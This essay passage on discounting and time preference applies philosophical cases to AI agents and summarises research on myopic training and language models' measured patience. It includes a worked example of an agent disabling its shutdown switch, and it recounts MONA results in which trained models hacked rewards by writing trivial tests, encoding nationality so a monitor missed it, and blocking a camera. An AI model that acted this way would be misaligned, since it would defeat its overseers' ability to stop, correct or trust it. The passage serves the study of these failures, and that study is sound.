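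A hedonist avoids most of these problems, because he thinks only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes. Nothing Hare does at eighteen can make his boyhood more pleasant, so the boy's wish gives him no reason to drive trains unless he would enjoy it now. The nobleman's ideals matter only through their effects on how he feels. The hedonist will add up how happy the nobleman would be in each year under A, B and C, regardless of which values he has in which year. It may still be hard to compare a landowner's contentment with a socialist's satisfaction, but that is a problem of measuring feelings that would arise even if his values never changed.

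The nobleman will probably object to the hedonist that he doesn't want to be the sort of person who could be happy living off the peasants. A similar disagreement could arise about Ana. Suppose she expects to join a religious order before 2046 and to welcome suffering as a discipline. On a desire-based account, the 10 units of pain might then not harm her, or might even benefit her, and she would have to decide whether to go by her present values or her later ones. For a hedonist, her conversion makes no difference unless it changes how the pain feels.

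## Discounting and short horizons in artificial agents

Ana's refusal of the treatment is imprudent because the pain in 2046 will be bad for her. A computer program could be imprudent in this sense only if things could go well or badly for it, and philosophers dispute whether that is true of any AI system. But a program can be short-sighted even if nothing is good or bad for it. Suppose an owner tells a program to maximise her warehouse's sales this week. The program does what she asked and sells all the stock, but it doesn't order more. Next month the shelves are empty, and the owner and her customers lose out.

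Whether an agent neglects its own future good is a separate question from whether its objective gives little weight to later outcomes. A person, for example, who ruins her health working on a cathedral that her grandchildren will finish neglects her own future for an objective with a very long horizon. Most research on short-sighted artificial agents is about their objectives. Saying that such an agent cares about later rewards means only that its objective gives them weight.

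*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses Parfit's example of Future Tuesday Indifference to separate intelligence from rationality. Parfit imagines a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and the man could have as much of this skill as anyone. Bostrom takes no view on whether the man is irrational, and says only that his indifference is "not necessarily unintelligent". The example supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's final goal could be almost anything, however intelligent or unintelligent the agent is.

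If Bostrom is right, we could prove Sidgwick's principle and still know little about what a capable machine will do, because the machine could violate a requirement of reason and still plan extremely well. Skill at planning could even make things worse. If Parfit's man planned well enough, he would foresee on Monday that he will want to cancel Tuesday's operation, and he would make a booking that nobody can cancel.

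### The discounted return

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself so as to receive more. Its target is usually the discounted return,

*r*₀ + *g* *r*₁ + *g*² *r*₂ + *g*³ *r*₃ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward at the present step, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. This is exponential discounting applied to a stream of rewards, with *g* as the discount factor, and computer scientists often call it geometric discounting.

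Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that the discount factor *g* can be interpreted as the agent having a 1 − *g* chance of dying at each step and not caring what happens after its death. Such an agent would collect 1/(1 − *g*) rewards on average, or ten if *g* is 0.9. This number is only a rough measure of the agent's horizon, because at *g* = 0.9 about 35 per cent of the total weight still falls on rewards after the first ten steps.

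Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 1 at every step forever, or receive nothing for ten steps and then 2 at every step forever. With a discount factor of *g*, the first option is worth 1/(1 − *g*) and the second 2*g*¹⁰/(1 − *g*). Waiting is therefore better only if 2*g*¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires *g* to be above about 0.933.

| Discount factor | Rough horizon in steps | Value of not waiting | Value of waiting |
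|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 0.933 | 15 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 181 |

The agent with *g* = 0.9 turns down a permanent doubling of its income even though it can predict the later rewards perfectly. It would wait if waiting tripled its income instead, since that option is worth about 10.5 to it.

The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how fast the agent acts. With *g* = 0.99, the horizon is a tenth of a second for a program that takes a thousand steps a second and 100 days for one that takes one step a day.

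### Which short-sighted agents are inconsistent

Strotz showed that only exponential discounting guarantees that a person will stick to her plans, assuming she discounts in the same way at every date. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let an agent change the weights it gives to future rewards as it gets older. They prove that it will keep to its plans in every possible environment if and only if its later weights are proportional to its initial ones. For example, if on day 1 it counts a reward on day 20 for half as much as one on day 10, it must still do so on day 9.

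| Scheme | What the agent counts | Consistent over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by *g* | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | Everything up to a set date fully, and nothing after it | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | A reward's weight falls quickly at first and then slowly | No |
| Constant horizon | The next *H* steps fully, and nothing after them | No |

An agent with a short horizon that moves forward at each step can postpone a reward forever. Suppose the agent counts only the present step and the next one, and can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits, intending to collect then. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It repeats this at every step and never collects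 the reward. An agent that discounts geometrically, multiplying a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, plans from the start to collect at the third step and does so.

An agent that knows it will keep changing its mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game, much as Hedden treats Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always a policy that no self at any single step would gain by departing from. This game has two such policies. Cashing in at the first odd-numbered step yields 1/2, and cashing in at the first even-numbered step yields 2/3. Both are better than zero, but the theory alone doesn't settle which policy the agent's selves will follow, and Lattimore and Hutter regard this as a further reason to avoid inconsistent discounting schemes altogether.

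In practice, an agent's changes of plan often do little harm. Many game-playing programs have a constant horizon, looking a fixed number of moves ahead, but they seldom procrastinate, because few games keep rewarding delay. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose discount weights are nearly consistent over time loses little by changing its plans.

The same distinction applies to two of the earlier human cases, both of which involve an arbitrary cutoff. Ana's indifference to everything after seventy works like a fixed lifetime, so it never makes her change her plans. Parfit's imaginary man cares half as much about anything more than twelve months away, so his cutoff moves forward as time passes. Today he prefers the longer, later pain, but in two months both pains will fall within the year and he will prefer the shorter one.

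An agent with *g* = 0, which counts only the present step, is a borderline case. It fails the formal test because today it is indifferent about what it will do tomorrow, but tomorrow it will have a preference. Still, it never reverses a preference, because today it has none about tomorrow. In this respect it resembles the version of Ana who cares only about today.

Agents with hyperbolic weights or a moving cutoff are therefore incoherent over time, in the sense that they can defeat their own plans. Agents that discount steeply at a constant rate, stop caring about outcomes after a set date or count only the present step merely have short-term goals. These may be terrible goals to give a machine, but we can't show this by pointing to an internal conflict.

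### Why a designer might want a short horizon

An agent whose final goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by still being around later. Bostrom concludes that such an agent has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, much as Parfit's Russian nobleman tried to protect his ideals from his older self. Neither reason requires prudence, provided the agent's goal extends far enough into the future.

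The waiting example works the same way for resources. If it takes ten unrewarded steps to acquire machines that double an agent's output, the agent with *g* = 0.99 will acquire them and the agent with *g* = 0.9 will not.

Avoiding shutdown similarly means giving up reward now to get more later. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until its operators switch it off. It can disable the switch and run for ever, but it receives no reward while disabling it.

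| Discount factor | When the operators switch it off | Steps needed to disable the switch | Value of complying | Value of disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | After 20 steps | 5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | After 20 steps | 5 | 18.2 | 95.1 |
| 0.9 | After 3 steps | 1 | 2.7 | 9.0 |

The shorter horizon makes the agent comply with a distant shutdown but not an imminent one. A fixed lifetime works better here. If the agent cares about nothing after the third step, complying is worth 3 and disabling the switch only 2. An agent that counts only the present step would also comply, because disabling the switch would mean giving up a reward now.

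An agent with a short horizon also largely ignores harm that comes late, so someone else has to look further ahead. With a discount factor of *g* = 0.9, the agent would accept 1 extra unit of reward now even if it lost 100 units fifty steps later, because the later loss counts for only about half a unit.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives this job to an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the overseer estimates how useful the agent's action will be for the rest of the task, and this estimate becomes part of the reward. Training then adjusts the agent to maximise the reward for that step alone, as if *g* were 0. Similarly, a friend could offer the version of Ana who cares only about today a treat worth 3 units of pleasure this afternoon if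 she has the treatment. Ana would then have the treatment, but her friend would have supplied the foresight.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. In the multi-step kind, an early step is worthwhile only because of what it makes possible later. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early step because the later reward followed it. Under MONA, the reward for the early step depends only on the overseer's judgment of it at the time. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the hack, as long as the early step doesn't look especially useful.

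Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings, giving ordinary training and MONA exactly the same rewards each time.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass its own tests. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was high and its score on separate, better tests was low. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.)

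In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same figures with suspicion when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English". The monitor did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as it could have without using nationality.

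The third was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera with one block and collect the reward twice, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval they could find one at which it did well without cheating.

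This protection disappears if approval depends on how the action turns out. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. The overseer therefore has to judge an action by whether it looks sensible beforehand rather than by its results.

That condition is also the method's main drawback, because it excludes good plans that nobody understands. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. The method also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as code that looks up the expected answers, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues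 don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They propose it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to check.

They also describe a compromise in which the agent counts only the next *M* rewards and leaves everything later to the overseer. Unlike a low discount factor, this gives later rewards no direct weight, however large they are. But the cutoff moves forward as time passes, which can lead to the kind of inconsistency that Lattimore and Hutter describe.

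### What the training objective leaves open

The discount factor is part of the procedure that adjusts a model during training, so the trained model does not necessarily have an objective with the same discount factor. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the model will behave. They note that language models learn by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, yet produce coherent paragraphs. If developers give a model a stable character, it might pursue long-term aims that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

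MONA shows how this could happen. Suppose an overseer approves of whatever she thinks will help a company over the next year. One model might learn to do what she will approve of now, while another might come to care about how the company does over that year. If the two choose the same actions throughout training, they earn the same rewards, and *g* is 0 for both. Their actions may differ only when the overseer is absent or mistaken. The opposite can happen too. If every training task ends after ten steps, a model that cares about the next ten steps and one that cares about the next ten thousand may get identical scores.

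The length of the tasks a model can finish does not show how far ahead its objective reaches. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" for the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measures ability. A model could complete a week's worth of work through thousands of steps, each taken for immediate approval, and give no weight to anything later. A model that gives great weight to the next century could still fail at a short task such as booking a train ticket.

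### Measured time preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues studied how language models weigh the future by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model would be indifferent. A model that was indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in two years, for example, would value money two years away at half as much as money now.

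They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's answers. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely and the exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. But they excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only models that had something like a stable preference.

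A hyperbolic discount curve eventually lies above any exponential one that discounts at all, but the weight it gives to the next five years depends on how steep it is. A hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 per month values $1,000 in five years at about $16, while an exponential discounter who takes off 1 per cent a month values it at about $547. Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that larger models "place considerable weight on future value" therefore doesn't follow from the hyperbolic shape of the models' discount curves.

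The shape of the discount curve matters for consistency, perhaps more than it does for people. A person with hyperbolic preferences today may grow more patient and never reverse them, whereas a model that nobody retrains will tend to give the same answer to a question next year as it does now. An agent built on a model with hyperbolic preferences could therefore easily reverse those preferences, unless the prompt included a record of its earlier plan and that record affected its answer.

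Studies disagree about how patient language models are. In *Can LLMs Capture Intertemporal Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people, and GPT-3.5 put getting the money sooner ahead of everything else. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people over delays from a month to fifty years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. Their models had discount rates (*k*) below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in a hundred days is worth at least $67 to the models and about $43 to a typical person. The studies used different models and questions, so the change may not mean that models in general have become more patient.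 When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let the models reason in writing first, a model with 4 billion parameters became less patient and one with 8 billion became more patient.

Other work raises the question of whether models have a stable time preference to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used one neutral instruction and varied the amounts and delays. A model with a sensible time preference should choose the later sum more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows, but most of the models, including several designed to reason before answering, did not show this pattern. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) inferred discount factors from a job-search task in which a worker gets wage offers one at a time and can accept or keep looking. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. The models' decisions in this task were harder to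 explain as rational choices than their decisions about dividing money, and their preferences were more fragile.

A study of risk suggests one reason to be careful with fitted discount curves. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences could change when the researchers moved an option in the list or added a clearly worse one. These changes made a visible difference only when a model was close to indifferent. Discount curves like GPT-4o's are fitted entirely to estimated points of indifference, so if time preferences behave the same way, the curves are based on the least reliable answers.

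An experiment on a model's patience can also end up measuring the patience of a character described in the prompt. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung 2026) adapted Mischel's marshmallow experiment for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model could eat an imaginary marshmallow at any minute for 1 point or wait until the end for 2. It waited in 76 per cent of 19,200 runs. But the odds of its eating in any given minute were about 66 times as high when the prompt said it was a child as when the prompt said it was an adult. When the prompt gave no age and no feelings about sweets, the model nearly always waited. Requiring it to question itself before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42 per cent.

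Those results look more like the model's idea of how a child behaves than an attitude of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange that supports this reading. When someone asked a model how it had arrived at its answers to a series of money choices, it replied that it has no use for money and had estimated a discount rate common among people. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but its claim to have no use for money is hard to dispute. No model receives the $1,000, so these choices show at most how it would weigh sooner and later outcomes for somebody else, not whether it neglects its own future good.

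Another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues is easier to interpret because it has a right answer. They offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a date for assessing the result. (They call this date the "time horizon", a third use of the phrase.) If the date is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, chose the later sum about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. In Bostrom's terms, a wrong answer here is a failure of intelligence and is not evidence of how much the model cares about the future.

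Developers may be able to change a model's time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the parts of Qwen3-4B that most affected its choices between sooner and later rewards. By adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, they raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, and reversing the pattern pushed the model towards the short term. Stronger settings made its writing worse. Buchanan and Foster controlled attitudes to risk more precisely, using further training to set them to chosen levels in one model. Neither result shows that a preference set in this way would last through a long task in which the model acts on its own, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.
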